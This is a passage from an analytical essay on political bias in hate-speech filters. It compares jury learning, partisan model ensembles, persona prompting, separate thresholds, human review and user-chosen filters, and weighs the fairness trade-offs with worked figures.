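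The new model's F1 score was 59.5%, compared with 57.3% for a model trained on majority labels, and training took 22 minutes instead of 20. Precision rose from 49.5% to 59.0%, but recall fell from 68.8% to 60.0%. These figures imply that, for every 1,000 hateful posts, the majority-label model caught 688 and wrongly flagged about 700 harmless ones, while the new model caught 600 and wrongly flagged about 420. The majority-label model wrongly flagged "Are the democrats guilty of treason?", and the new model did not. Not flagging such questions would matter in a campaign, but the team did not compare errors by political side.

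*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets a platform choose whose predicted judgements count. Its data included the ratings and political affiliations of 17,280 annotators. A moderator sets the make-up of a 12-person jury, for example six liberals and six conservatives. The system draws many juries of that make-up, predicts each member's rating and reports the median jury's verdict. It can also find the smallest change in membership that would reverse the verdict, or add partisan jurors only when a post is about politics.

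An annotator's party is a rough guide to their judgement. An ordinary model's predictions of individual ratings were wrong by an average of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 4. The error fell to 0.81 when the model used only the annotators' groups, including party, race and gender, and to 0.61 when it also used information about each person, so most of the improvement came from the individual information.

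Gordon and colleagues asked moderators to design juries, and the 16 designs they analysed changed 14% of the filter's decisions. The designs mainly added non-white and non-binary jurors and did not significantly change the share of liberal or conservative seats, so the 14% figure does not measure the effect of political balancing. Jury learning makes the choice of jurors visible, but someone still has to choose them, and the dataset's makers have to collect and protect sensitive details about annotators.

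*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree, so it doesn't need those details. It reports better results than majority labels or a separate model for each annotator, with fewer resources than the separate models require. The groups may not match political parties, though, so an auditor would need to know the annotators' politics to check whether each party is represented.

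### Combining partisan models

Feng and colleagues combined filters built on left-leaning and right-leaning text, expecting each to make up for the others' weaknesses. The combination reached a balanced accuracy of 90.21%, compared with 88.78% for the best single partisan filter. On a larger hate-speech dataset, it reached 91.84%, compared with 90.19%. The original RoBERTa, which the comparison left out, had scored 90.26% on that dataset, which reduces the combination's lead there from 1.65 to 1.58 percentage points.

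Feng and colleagues reported no results by target group for the combination, so these averages do not show whether it narrowed any gap. If accuracy rose from 90% to 93% on posts about one group and from 87% to 88% on posts about another, the average would improve while the gap grew from 3 points to 5.

The improvement may not depend on the models' politics either. Several models often do better together than alone because some of their random mistakes cancel out. The team could have tested this by combining four models trained on non-partisan text, but did not. Combining models also multiplies the computation required, and Feng and colleagues note that people may have to settle disagreements between the models.

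A cheaper version would give one language model several political roles. *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* found that such roles had a weak effect, so this would probably change little for hateful memes, but it could matter more for attacks on parties. At the rates Civelli and colleagues found for Llama-3.1-70B, choosing a left-wing or right-wing role at random for each post would catch about 57% of attacks on Democrats and 62% of those on Republicans. The gap would be 5 points, compared with 9 or 19 when using only one of the roles. However, the posts about the two parties were not matched, and nobody measured how often posts were wrongly flagged.

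### Separate thresholds and equal flag rates

Separate thresholds can correct a filter that scores one side's posts too high. In the original Harbour example, a threshold of 0.9 for posts with Harbour's slogan and 0.5 for posts with Meadow's would flag both posts about rats and neither harmless one. The platform could choose the threshold based on the slogan in the text. To set thresholds by each author's side instead, it would have to know or guess everyone's politics, and many users might object to that more than to the original gap.

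Separate thresholds do more harm when a platform uses them to flag both sides at the same rate even though one side writes a larger share of hateful posts. In the earlier example, sides A and B each wrote 10,000 posts, and the filter had the same error rates for both. A wrote 200 hateful posts and B wrote 600. The table shows what would happen if the platform lowered A's threshold until the filter flagged as many posts from A as from B, or raised B's threshold until it flagged as few from B as from A. The table assumes that the scores of hateful and harmless posts follow bell curves of equal width.

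| Side and threshold | Posts flagged | Hateful posts missed | Harmless posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, original | 356 | 40 | 196 |
| A, lowered | 668 | 21 | 489 |
| B, original | 668 | 120 | 188 |
| B, raised | 356 | 270 | 26 |

Lowering A's threshold would catch 19 more hateful posts but would also wrongly flag 293 more harmless ones. Raising B's would spare 162 harmless posts but leave another 150 hateful ones online. Those hateful posts would harm the people B's supporters attack, who had no part in the dispute over flag rates.

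Defenders of equal flag rates can reply that the base rates may be wrong, because they come from labellers with political views or from other filters. Cao and colleagues treat their models' outputs as proxies rather than the truth, partly because the models may have picked up biases from their training data. When Zhou and colleagues compared Black and white authors, they explicitly assumed that both groups were equally likely to write toxic posts.

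Suppose this reply is right about side B, and only 200 of its 600 posts labelled hateful really are. The original filter would then have wrongly flagged 508 of B's harmless posts, or 5.2%, compared with 2% of A's. Raising B's threshold until the two sides' flag rates matched would reduce that to about 2.5%. But if the filter scores the mislabelled posts like the hateful ones, it would catch only 110 of B's 200 hateful posts instead of 160. Equal flag rates would therefore remove most of the unfairness to B's speakers, but would protect the targets of B's hateful posts less than the targets of A's. Correcting the labels and retraining the filter would address the cause, provided that the two sides could agree on the corrections.

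### Human review of disputed posts

A platform can send posts to human reviewers when a model predicts that annotators would disagree. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues measured this predicted disagreement by multiplying the share of predicted votes for "hate" by the share against. The product is 0 when the votes are unanimous and 0.25 when they split evenly. It averaged 0.049 when their model was right and 0.170 when the model was wrong.

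The team proposed sending uncertain posts to moderators but did not test how well moderators would judge them. This review would probably be better at correcting wrongful flags than at catching missed hate, because uncertainty averaged 0.199 for harmless posts that the model flagged and 0.141 for hateful posts that it missed. Some of the missed posts had almost no predicted dissent, so moderators would never see them.

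Human reviewers also have political views, so a single reviewer could replace the filter's slant with their own. A panel of reviewers from several parties would reduce that risk but take longer. Posts about elections would probably have to wait for a decision more often than posts about sport, because partisans disagree about them, and a correct decision could come after the vote.

### Filters that users choose

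Wich and colleagues suggest that platforms let users choose among filters labelled as partisan. Every filter would block obvious hate speech but classify borderline posts by the norms of its own political group. They did not build or test such a system.

Letting users choose their filter would make some mistakes less harmful. If a left-wing filter wrongly hid a complaint about Angela Merkel, people using other filters could still read it, whereas a deletion would remove it for everyone. Users would also know which political norms their filter reflected, which they seldom do now.

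However, the targets of abuse do not choose the filters that other people use. A Meadow voter could hide insults to Meadow voters from her own feed, but her neighbours might choose a filter that let them through. Her neighbours could believe or repeat a false accusation against her, or join in harassing her, and she might not see the posts in time to respond. In the German experiment, for example, the right-wing filter would have let the "Gutmenschen" insult through to the readers most likely to share it.

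The platform would still have to decide what counts as obvious hate. If Harbour's supporters want that category to cover only threats and Meadow's want it to include calling migrants rats, they are arguing about the same posts as before. User-chosen filters therefore work better for insults and swearing, which mainly harm the reader, than for posts that encourage others to attack someone.
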